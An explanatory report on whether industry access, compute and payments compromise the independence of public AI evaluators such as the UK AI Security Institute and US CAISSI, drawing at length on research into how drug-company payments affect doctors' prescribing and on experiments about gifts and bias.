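# Industry payments and the independence of public AI evaluation and advisory bodies

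## What are public AI evaluators and advisers, and what would make them independent?

A public AI evaluator is a government body that tests artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. An AI advisory body is a panel of experts whom a government or an international organisation appoints to weigh evidence and advise it. Governments have set up both since 2023, as models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rapidly became more capable. Evaluators depend on these same companies for much of what they need. The companies decide who may test a model before its release and employ many of the people who know how to test it, and some give public bodies money or free computing. Medicine has long had a similar problem, and researchers have spent decades measuring how drug companies' payments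 affect doctors' judgement.

### The main bodies

Britain opened the first state evaluator in November 2023. This body, the AI Security Institute, tests models, researches ways to make them safer and informs policymakers about the risks. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Taxpayers fund it, although AI companies contribute to some of its work. It is part of the government and still lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) covers that department's disbandment.

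The UK institute cannot compel a company to do anything. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a brief breakdown in cooperation in the autumn of 2026 in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The White House reportedly asked the leading developers to hold new models back from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their reviews, and it took 17 days for the institute to regain access.

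The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to NIST, the centre tests models for risks to national security, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and is tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so part of its mandate is to help the firms whose models it assesses.

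Like its British counterpart, the US centre relies on developers' consent to test their models. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that the centre receives $10 million a year in public funding, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The centre has no statute of its own, but a House committee advanced a bill to create one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

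The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is funded by the EU budget. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a company that refuses to cooperate.

These three bodies also meet in a wider group, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has no authority over companies. Its members run joint tests and write guidance for other evaluators, such as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

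The United Nations General Assembly created an advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It does no testing and cannot set or enforce rules. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The *FAQ* does not list a funder for the panel.

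### Conflicts of interest, gifts and fees

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or the prospect of a job, could sway a professional judgement. It exists whether or not the judgement is swayed, so pointing one out is not an accusation of wrongdoing. Disclosure means making the interest known without removing it, while recusal means staying out of the particular decision it could affect. For example, a panel member who declares shares in an AI company but still helps to draft the chapter on its products has disclosed the conflict without recusing themselves. Recusal would require leaving the drafting of that chapter to others.

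Secondments and compute credits are also common around AI evaluators. In a secondment, an employee of one organisation works for another for a limited time, often while the home employer keeps the job open or continues to pay the salary. An engineer seconded from an AI company to a public evaluator may therefore be testing the products of a company she will return to. Compute credits are free or discounted use of a company's computers or AI models. They are valuable to evaluators because a serious test requires running a model many times, and each run costs money.

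It matters whether a benefit goes to a person or an institution. A speaking fee raises one person's income. Compute credits given to an institution do not make its staff any richer, but a research programme may come to depend on receiving more. The usual remedies, such as recusal, work better for individuals. One panel member can leave the room, but an institute whose whole job is to test a handful of companies' models can hardly recuse itself from testing them.

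Whether the payment is voluntary also matters. A company that makes a gift decides whether to give, how much, to whom and for how long. If the law sets a fee, the company owes it whatever it thinks of the recipient. The standard example is the user fee that drug makers pay the US Food and Drug Administration when they submit a new medicine for approval. The agency keeps the fee even if it rejects the medicine. An agency can still grow dependent on fee income as a whole, but an individual company cannot punish it for an unwelcome decision by withholding payment.

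Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues use a similar test in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who controls the resources that AI evaluation depends on. They count an evaluator as fully in control of a resource only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. By this test, a philanthropic grant gives an evaluator full control, while credits from a cloud or AI company give partial control at best.

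### Four decisions that outsiders can check

Independence is hard to observe directly because it is partly a state of mind. It is easier to find out who made a given decision. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, "without undue influence" from developers or infrastructure providers. In practice, independence depends on who decides what to test, how to test it, what to conclude and what to publish.

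An evaluator controls what it tests if it can choose the model and the danger to test for without asking anyone. It can always do this with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. NIST's list of the US centre's recent publications includes assessments of two open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But neither the US centre nor the UK institute can start testing an unreleased model on an American company's own servers until the developer agrees, so they have the least control over the models that most need testing before release.

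An evaluator's choice of method depends on how much access it has to the model. A developer may let outsiders only submit queries and read the answers, or may also let them inspect the model's internal workings. With query access alone, an evaluator can still be unable to test some safety properties rigorously, even if it wrote every question. Time and computing also limit testing. A body with a few days and a small allowance of runs will miss things that a longer search would find. One can check who controlled the choice of method by reading the access agreement and finding out who set its terms.

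In the network's joint tests, the members that design a test may not be the ones that run it. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They describe the EU AI Office as having the opposite role, running tests that others had designed. Kenya and the EU AI Office were both full participants, but each lacked control over part of the work.

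What to conclude is the hardest of the four to audit. An auditor can compare drafts and check whether a contract lets the developer alter findings, as opposed to correcting errors of fact. But an evaluator who expects to need the same company's next model has a reason to soften a sentence before anyone else sees it, and comparing drafts would not reveal that. The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker argued in 2021 that academics who rely on industry's computers face similar pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even where nobody censors them.

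Control over publication is more visible. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, told the Prime Minister in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), records the exchange. A redaction does not prove improper influence, because companies have trade secrets and a full account of how a model got round its safeguards could help others do the same. The useful facts are who makes the final decision on cuts and whether readers can tell that material was removed.

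An evaluator might make all four decisions freely once and then be unable to test again, so Adan and colleagues add two background conditions: the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going from one model to the next. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who designed their own work but ran it on infrastructure that others controlled were never rated more than partially independent. The ratings depend partly on whether an evaluator can continue without risk to its access, so these projects could hardly have been rated fully independent. The study documents how common this dependence is, but doesn't establish whether it changed any finding.

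### Independence from industry and from government

A government, like a company, can take any of the four decisions away from an evaluator. Most discussion of payments concerns industry, but the public evaluators described here are part of the state, so they may depend heavily on ministers even if they don't depend on companies.

The UK institute is close to the centre of power. In September 2026 its Vice-Chair, Jade Leung, also became Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This closeness gets the institute heard. Two months later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which the institute had warned him that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, and he promised to publish it. But the institute's position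 inside government does not guarantee that it could as easily publish a finding that embarrassed the government.

ABC News reported that officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The pause in publishing was either partial or short, because NIST now lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. Members of Congress had been asking specifically about the centre's reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing.

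More public money would reduce an evaluator's need for help from companies, but it would also give ministers more control over the evaluator. Dependence on companies and dependence on governments can also overlap. The UK institute relied on developers' goodwill, so anyone with influence over the developers could affect it, as a foreign government did in the 17-day episode. The UN panel is formally more independent, because its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and its findings do not need United Nations approval.

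### The inference from medicine

Much of the worry about industry support for AI evaluators rests on an analogy with medicine. Payments from drug companies sway doctors, and AI evaluators and advisers are experts in a similar position, so payments from AI companies may sway them too.

The first premise is a factual claim, and researchers can test it by comparing what companies paid doctors with what those doctors prescribed. "Sway" here means a shift in what doctors decide on average, which can happen without a bribe and without the doctors knowing.

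The second premise is that an AI evaluator who receives support from a model's developer is in a similar position to a doctor who receives benefits from a drug company. The doctor chooses a medicine for a patient who cannot assess the choice, and the company sells one of the options. The evaluator judges a model for a public that cannot assess the judgement, and the developer has supplied access, computing or a colleague's salary. How similar the two cases are depends on whether the benefit goes to a person or an institution, whether the company can withdraw it, and which of the four decisions it affects.

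## How much do industry payments change what doctors prescribe?

Most of the research comparing payments with prescriptions comes from the United States, which publishes records of both. Since August 2013, drug and device makers have had to report their payments to individual doctors in a federal register called Open Payments. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, releases data on what each doctor prescribes. Researchers who join the two sets of records count anything of value as a payment, including a sandwich. About 67% of US doctors received at least one payment between 2015 and 2017, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020).

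### Cheap meals and brand-name drugs

The best-known study of these records is *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016). It covered 279,669 doctors who prescribed drugs from at least one of four common classes. Two of the classes are used mainly to treat high blood pressure, and the others are antidepressants and statins, which lower cholesterol. For the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each class, the team checked whether doctors who had eaten a meal at which its maker promoted it were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives.

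They chose classes with cheap generic drugs that experts consider about as effective, so switching to the brand would cost more without an obvious gain for the patient. Medicare patients paid an average of $40 to $80 a month out of pocket for brand-name drugs and about $1 for generics, DeJong said in UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe* (2016). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large health system for former soldiers, left all four brands off its list of approved drugs.

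Between August and December 2013, the doctors received 63,524 payments linked to the four drugs. Meals made up 95% of these payments and cost less than $20 on average. In a conference abstract on the same data, DeJong and colleagues put the total value of the payments at $1.4 million. After adjusting for each doctor's specialty, practice setting, demographics and volume of prescriptions, the researchers found that doctors who had received a single meal prescribed the promoted drug at a higher rate in all four classes.

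The team reported the differences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A drug with 10% of the prescriptions in its class has odds of 10 to 90, or 0.111. An odds ratio of 1.18, the figure for the statin rosuvastatin, would raise those odds to 0.131, or a share of about 11.6%. The drug would therefore gain between one and two prescriptions in every hundred, rather than 18.

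The table applies the same arithmetic to the actual drugs. The starting share is the average among all doctors in the study, so the implied share is approximate. The last column uses figures from Chemistry World to compare doctors who received meals on four or more days with doctors who received none.

| Drug | Share of its class | Odds ratio with one meal | Share this implies | Prescribing rate with meals on four or more days |
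|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% | 1.8 times |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% | 5.4 times |
| Olmesartan (Benicar) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% | 4.5 times |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% | 3.4 times |

UCSF's summary said that one meal made doctors "up to two times as likely" to prescribe the promoted drug. That is right for desvenlafaxine, but so few patients took it that a doubling meant fewer than one extra prescription in a hundred.

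Doctors who received more meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at still higher rates. But larger sums were not clearly associated with larger differences in prescribing. DeJong and colleagues report in their abstract that honoraria (fees for services such as giving talks) averaged $1,065, over fifty times the price of a typical meal. Yet the odds ratios for honoraria ranged from 1.20 to 2.03, about the same as for one meal. If doctors were simply selling prescriptions, we would expect larger payments to go with larger differences.

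### Many studies with the same weakness

Most other analyses have found the same pattern. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, searched for every study of the question up to September 2020. They found 36 studies containing 101 analyses, 89 of which showed more prescribing among paid doctors. Thirty studies had only positive results, and the other six had a mixture of positive and null results.

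Twenty-five of the 36 studies looked for and found a dose-response relationship, in which prescribing rises with the number or value of payments. Nine found a link in time between payment and prescribing. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that these patterns "suggest a causal relationship". They also judged 21 of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, meaning that design flaws could have badly distorted the results, and warned that researchers may have left null results unpublished.

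An earlier review by Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), covered a wider range of contact with companies, including sales visits, free drug samples and sponsored courses. The reviewers found 19 studies and could pool the results of six. The pooled odds ratio was 2.52, and it changed little when they dropped the weakest studies. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate. There are null results for particular outcomes. Another review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* (2017), reports no significant link between attending industry-paid lunches or dinners and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug.

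Companies choose whom to pay, which weakens nearly all this evidence. A sales representative with a limited budget for lunches has good reason to spend it on doctors who already like the product or who treat many patients who could take it. Those doctors would prescribe more of the drug than their colleagues even if the lunches had no effect. Holly Campbell of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug makers' trade group, raised a version of this objection to the work on meals, saying the researchers could not tell whether the prescriptions came before or after the meals. Campbell was right about the timing. The payment records began in August 2013, but the prescribing data covered the whole of that year, so many of the prescriptions predated any meal in the records.

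A large sample doesn't correct for companies' choice of doctors. The 95% confidence interval for rosuvastatin ran only from 1.17 to 1.18, but it measures chance error and would be just as narrow if that choice explained the whole difference. A dose-response relationship doesn't prove that payments change prescribing either, because companies may most often visit the doctors who already prescribe the most. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, a review of painkiller prescribing published in March 2026, reports that its eight studies of payment intensity showed more prescribing with greater payment, even at low amounts, but warns that targeting could produce the same pattern.

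Research on long-acting insulin gives an idea of how much targeting could matter. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (2021) covers 102,590 doctors, with the paid and unpaid groups matched on recorded characteristics. Doctors who received payments for the insulins in 2016 had 57.8 more claims for them in 2017 than doctors who did not. But the change in claims from 2016 to 2017 was only 2.4 claims larger in the paid group, so about 96% of the gap already existed in the year of the payments. Some of that earlier gap may have come from payments made in 2016 or before, so 2.4 claims probably underestimates the full effect, but 57.8 is almost certainly far too high.

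### Following the same doctors over time

A better approach is to compare each doctor's prescribing before and after a payment. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to 20 patients a month before a company first buys her lunch and 22 afterwards, while similar doctors who get no lunch go from 20 to 21. The drug's growing popularity accounts for one of her two extra patients, and the lunch may account for the other. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. A doctor's long-standing preference for the drug can't bias the result, because it was present both before and after the lunch. The result can still be wrong if companies pick doctors whose prescribing was about to rise, so researchers check whether paid and unpaid doctors' prescribing followed the same trend before the first payment.

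*Drug firms' payments and physicians' prescribing behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) applied this method to drugs that Medicare patients take at home. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 5.2% after a payment, and small payments also had an influence, according to a later paper on cancer drugs, *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024). The later paper has one of the cleanest designs in the field and covered more than 20,000 doctors and 99 drugs that doctors give by infusion or injection. Meals made up 97% of the payments, and 90% of the payments were below $35.

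Carey and colleagues looked only at doctors who had gone at least a year without a payment for the drug. Before the first payment, these doctors' spending on the drug ran parallel to that of doctors who never received one. It jumped in the month of the payment, stayed higher for about ten months and then faded. The average increase was $41 a month on a base of about $1,000, or 4%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. It is hard to see how companies could consistently time payments, across thousands of doctors, to the month in which each doctor was about to change her prescribing anyway.

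The researchers required a year without payments, which excluded the doctors with the closest ties to companies. Their estimate therefore applies to occasional contact and is weak evidence about doctors who see the same representative every few weeks.

Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, studied more regular contact between drug companies and doctors. They tracked prescriptions of three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, from 2014 to 2016, when companies spent $103 million on payments to doctors to promote these drugs. Many doctors received food, with a median value of $13. Fewer than 1% received speaking or consulting fees, which were typically over $2,000 each, and most of those doctors were paid repeatedly.

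Each calendar quarter in which a doctor received food raised prescribing of the promoted drug by about 5%, and each quarter with a fee raised it by about 6%. Doctors who received fees were already treating far more patients with these drugs, so a quarter with a fee produced about six times as many extra patients as a quarter with food.

The parallel-trends check was less reassuring here than in the cancer study. Doctors who went on to receive payments were already increasing their use of the drugs faster than their colleagues. Agha and Zeltzer estimated and removed this earlier trend, and found that prescribing accelerated after the first payment. The result assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line.

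The researchers also addressed targeting by looking at doctors whom the company had not paid. They defined two doctors as peers if they shared at least 11 Medicare patients in a year. When one doctor received a fee, each of her peers prescribed about 1.8% more of the drug. Because the company had not selected the peers, its choice of whom to pay is less likely to explain the increase, although doctors who share patients may also share prescribing preferences. The increase remained when the researchers controlled for regional trends, and it was larger among doctors who shared more patients. A paid doctor had more than 60 peers on average, so the peers' extra prescriptions together outnumbered her own.

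Estimates in dollars look more dramatic. *The Cost of Influence*, a 2022 working paper by Newham and Valente on diabetes drugs, estimated that doctors' prescribing costs rose by $30 for every dollar they received. The published version (2024) lowers the figure to $23. These ratios are large mainly because a meal costs far less than a year's supply of a brand-name drug. The working paper also estimated that a ban on gifts would cut spending on diabetes drugs by 3% to 4%, a figure that is easier to interpret.

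Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2018) compared hospitals that ban promotional meals with those that don't, and reached a much larger estimate, that payments raised statin prescribing by 73%. Agha and Zeltzer suggest that this figure captures a doctor's whole relationship with a company over the years, whereas their own 5% is the effect of one more quarter with a meal, which would explain part of the gap. But hospitals that ban meals may differ from others in many ways that also affect prescribing, so the 73% deserves less confidence than estimates based on following individual doctors.

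All these figures are averages, and doctors seem to differ a good deal. Huang, Li and Basu, in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, linked payment and prescribing records to an experiment in which 267 doctors repeatedly divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. They classed 18% of the doctors as altruistic, meaning that they gave clearly more weight to the stranger's gain than to their own. The other doctors received $1,775 more a year from industry on average, roughly double the altruists' total, and prescribed more of a promoted drug after a payment. The altruists did not prescribe more after a payment, and in some comparisons they prescribed less.

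However, the altruistic group contained only about 48 people, and the researchers had not specified these outcomes in advance. In the full sample, the altruistic doctors' prescribing was also already following a different trend before payment. This difference disappeared only when the researchers restricted the comparison to doctors who received a payment for the drug at some point. The finding is a reason to doubt that all doctors respond to payments in the same way, but it is too fragile to show which doctors are unaffected.

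### Do the payments carry useful information?

Drug companies accept that their visits affect prescribing and say this is the purpose, because representatives tell doctors about new evidence, new uses and side effects. Kimberly Wix, a spokeswoman for Daiichi Sankyo, which makes olmesartan, told Chemistry World that the company's meals "take place within an educational setting". On this view, doctors prescribe more of a drug after a company meal because they have learned about it.

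DeJong partly agreed about the mechanism. She told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that a $10 bagel sandwich could not influence a doctor as a gift, and that the time spent listening to the representative was what mattered. The payment records can't settle this, because the food and the sales pitch nearly always arrive together. What the studies measure is the effect of the two combined. (Psychologists have their own explanations of why the food might matter.)

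It is easier to test whether the extra prescribing is good for patients. If representatives were teaching doctors to use blood thinners well, doctors would prescribe them less often to patients at high risk of bleeding, the drugs' main danger. Agha and Zeltzer found no sign of this. After a meal, prescriptions of blood thinners of all kinds rose by 1.7% among both high-risk patients and everyone else. Some of the new patients probably benefited, because doctors at the time were prescribing blood thinners to only about half of the patients with an irregular heartbeat who met the guidelines for them.

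In the cancer study, total spending on cancer drugs in a doctor's practice rose by about 9% after her first payment, and the number of patients receiving them rose by about 6%. The share of her patients who died within a year did not fall detectably, even though the newly treated patients were healthier than average. Carey and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than about 0.74 percentage points, or 4% of the average death rate.

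They compare this with the fall of about 2 points they would have expected if the promoted drugs had worked as well as in trials. That benchmark looks too demanding because it assumes that a payment changes the treatment of all of a doctor's cancer patients, but spending rose by only 9%. If a tenth of the patients had switched to a drug that worked as well as in the trials, the average death rate would have fallen by about 0.2 points, which the study could not have detected.

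The paper's value-for-money estimate is also less one-sided than its title suggests. The central estimate is that patients gained nothing, but the results are also consistent with a modest benefit for those whose treatment changed. At the most favourable end of the margin of error, a year of life in good health cost about $37,000 in extra spending, which many health systems would accept. Adjusting for the newly treated patients being healthier raised that figure to about $140,000, more than most would accept.

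Other studies suggest that payments lower the quality of prescribing, though their designs are more open to the targeting objection. Medical Xpress' *Industry payments to physicians linked to use of some non-recommended and low-value* (2023) covers a study in The BMJ which found that cancer patients whose doctors took industry payments were more likely to receive some treatments that guidelines advise against or that offer little for their price. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, based on 667,278 doctors, reports that doctors who received any payment had higher odds of prescribing expensive drugs with no clear advantage over the alternatives. Some of these drugs were pills that combined two existing medicines, so a representative had little to teach doctors about them beyond their convenience.

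Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence for the companies' side. For specialised heart drugs with few substitutes, payments were associated with more prescribing among both altruistic and other doctors, as one would expect if the visits conveyed useful information. The two groups differed most on diabetes drugs and blood thinners, where several products do much the same job. Payments probably work through both information and influence, and the balance depends on the drug. Even where the information is useful, a company selling one of the options seems a poor choice to teach doctors about them. R. Adams Dudley, the senior scientist on the study of meals, pointed out that public bodies could fund independent education about new drugs and would probably save money.

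### How small a payment matters, and by how much

One study seems to contradict the findings on meals. According to ProPublica, Harvard Medical School researchers found that Massachusetts doctors who took more industry money prescribed a larger proportion of brand-name statins, but they found no significant increase among doctors who had received less than $2,000. On its face, this suggests a threshold below which payments do no harm.

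This null result is weak evidence for a threshold. The Massachusetts researchers counted money from industry in general, and a lunch promoting an antidepressant gives a doctor no reason to change her choice of statin. Studies that match each payment to the drug it promoted are more likely to detect a small effect. A single state also has far fewer doctors than the national data, and a 4% or 5% change is easy to miss in a small sample. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* reports a difference at payments well below $2,000. Prescribers there who took gifts worth less than $500 a year wrote prescriptions costing $114 on average, against $85 for those who took none. The paper acknowledges that the targeting objection applies to this comparison too, so it isn't conclusive either.

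The studies that follow doctors over time are stronger evidence on this point, and most of the payments they cover are far below $2,000. Nearly all the payments in the cancer study were meals under $35, and the typical food payment for blood thinners was $13. Prescribing rose in both cases. It is reasonably well established that an inexpensive meal and the conversation that comes with it shift prescribing on average, but nobody has established that the food alone would do so.

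The effect of any one meal is small. In the blood-thinner data, a quarter with a meal led to 0.06 extra patients per doctor per quarter. The data covered only a fraction of each doctor's patients, and scaling up by Agha and Zeltzer's factor gives about 0.3, or roughly one additional patient taking the drug for every three doctors who accept a meal. Nobody could detect an effect that small in an individual doctor's records, and the doctor would be unlikely to notice it.

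The payments are still profitable for the company. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that about $30 spent on food brought in roughly $260 of extra revenue each quarter. Fees of $3,000 in a quarter brought in only about $1,600 through the doctor who received them, but another $5,300 through her peers. Over three years, payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of the new blood thinners by 23%, and raised annual US spending on them from an estimated $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. This assumes that companies unable to pay doctors would not have cut their prices or advertised more in other ways. Most of the increase came from meals, because so many doctors had accepted them.

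## Why would a small gift influence a conscientious expert?

Few doctors would knowingly change a patient's medicine in return for a $13 lunch, and most would resent the suggestion. Economists and psychologists have proposed several other ways a small gift could affect a conscientious person's decisions. She may feel she owes the giver something, or come to see the evidence from the giver's side without noticing. The gift may simply get her to listen to the giver. She may accept it because she feels she has earned it, and she may hope for more. One lunch could work in several of these ways at once, so researchers have used experiments to separate them.

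### Returning a favour

People who receive a gift often feel obliged to give something back, even if they didn't ask for it. If this feeling explains the influence of industry gifts, a gift should influence the recipient even when it carries no information and the giver can never reward the recipient again. Malmendier and Schmidt created these conditions in a Munich laboratory for *You Owe Me* (2012).

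In each round, a student chose one of two products on behalf of another student, the client. The products were simple lotteries, so it was usually easy to tell which was better. The student choosing earned 20 tokens whatever she picked, while the seller of the chosen product earned 16 and the other seller earned nothing. Before either seller knew what the products were, one could give her two tokens. Everyone was anonymous, the groups changed after every round, and neither the sellers nor the client found out which product she had picked.

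When gifts were impossible, students chose the potential giver's product 34% of the time. They chose it 68% of the time when the seller gave the gift, and 21% when the seller could have given it but didn't. In some rounds, the giver's product was worse regardless of a person's attitude to risk, yet students who had received the gift still bought it for their clients 49% of the time. Fewer than 5% chose such a product when buying for themselves, so students were much more willing to return a favour at someone else's expense.

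Almost all the students said the seller had given the gift to influence them, so they weren't rewarding kindness. Tripling the gift reduced the share who favoured the giver from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that students felt less grateful for the larger gift because they expected sellers to pass it on. According to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), the final study involved 740 students and found the same pattern.

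The experiment probably overstates how much a professional would respond. Two tokens were a tenth of the student's pay for the round, so the gift was worth far more to her than a sandwich is to a doctor. She had no professional reputation to protect and could not refuse the gift. The gift was also the most noticeable event in each round, so some students may have guessed that the researchers expected them to react to it.

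Pan and Xiao (2016), in *It's Not Just the Thought That Counts*, tested whether people repay the gift itself or the giver's good intentions. Participants with $4 could give $2 to a stranger. The recipient later divided other money between the giver whose $2 had gone to her and another whose $2 had gone to someone else. She tended to favour her own giver, even when this cost the other giver more than hers gained, and even when neither had known that they could be repaid. A gift can therefore create a bias even if the giver wants nothing in return.

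Experienced business people also respond to small gifts. In the study *Hidden Persuaders* (Maréchal and Thöni, 2018), five sales representatives made 220 visits to Swiss pharmacies and drug stores. On about half of the visits, chosen at random, they first gave the buyer six tubes of toothpaste worth about $8 in total. Average sales were more than twice as high on these visits as on the others. But the gift tended to reduce sales when the representative and the buyer had never met, perhaps because a present from a stranger looks like a sales tactic. This last comparison was unplanned, so it is less certain than the main result.

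Other field experiments have found weak effects or none. Kessler, who tried to explain the mixed results, lists four settings in which researchers found no sign that people reciprocated gifts, and another in which the effect soon wore off. For *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (2021), DellaVigna, List and colleagues hired 446 people to stuff envelopes for charities. Some unexpectedly received double pay or a $14 thermos, but they did not work detectably faster.

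The same researchers then gave similar gifts to workers on another job and asked them to stay on without pay. Workers who had received nothing extra stayed for an average of 2.5 minutes, and gifts added between four and seven minutes. The results of the two experiments may have differed because output in the envelope task was hard to raise. Even a generous bonus for each envelope had increased it by only 12%. If gifts mainly affect behaviour that is easy to change, professional judgements could be quite vulnerable, because choosing one of two similar drugs over the other takes no extra effort.

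### Seeing the evidence from one side

An expert can favour a company while sincerely trying to be fair. She may look harder for evidence that supports the conclusion she prefers, or remember that evidence better. Psychologists call this self-serving bias when the conclusion benefits her. If she has this bias, even her private opinions should be slanted, and offering to pay her for accuracy should not remove the slant. It should be largest where the evidence is ambiguous.

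Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. They told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. This difference of 8 percentage points appeared even though no auditor stood to gain from either answer. The difference was not statistically significant on a second measure, the values that the auditors put on the disputed items.

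The auditors might have believed that advising an investor called for more caution. The team's second experiment dealt with this by asking for an impartial private opinion. It involved 112 members of the public in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients on the price of a fictional company, the agents privately estimated its true value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

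This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the client's own estimate. Each agent had read that estimate, which could have caused some of the gap through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing if their client did well, were biased too. The bias may have come from thinking through one side's arguments first, rather than from wanting that side to win. An expert who hears mainly from one company could develop the same bias even if she has no stake in the outcome.

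The form of the agents' pay made no significant difference to their private estimates, and in a third experiment, spending a few minutes getting to know the client didn't either. These null results are weak evidence, because each experiment divided only 56 agents among three conditions. They show that the bias can arise without money or friendship, but not that money and friendship are harmless.

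### Why experts think they are immune

Doctors often believe that gifts influence other doctors but not themselves. In *Of principles and pens*, Steinman and colleagues (2001) surveyed 117 trainee doctors at a university hospital programme, and 105 replied. Of these, 61% said that contact with industry did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. So at least 45% thought they were unaffected but did not think the same of other doctors.

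These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a trainee could be right that she is immune and that many others aren't. But her colleagues also consider themselves immune and doubt that she is, and she has no obvious way to tell who is right. The prescribing studies found that a typical meal changes a doctor's decisions too little for her to notice. She would probably report no influence whether or not there had been any, so her answer is very weak evidence.

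The agents in the valuation experiments knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private estimates by an average of $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their realising it.

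People sometimes recognise their own bias. Malmendier and Schmidt paid their students to estimate how often they had bought what the client wanted. The average answer was 64%, almost exactly right, though the students thought others had done worse. The students could easily see which product was better, so they knew when they were favouring a seller. Experts facing an ambiguous case have no such benchmark and are more like the agents who had to value a company.

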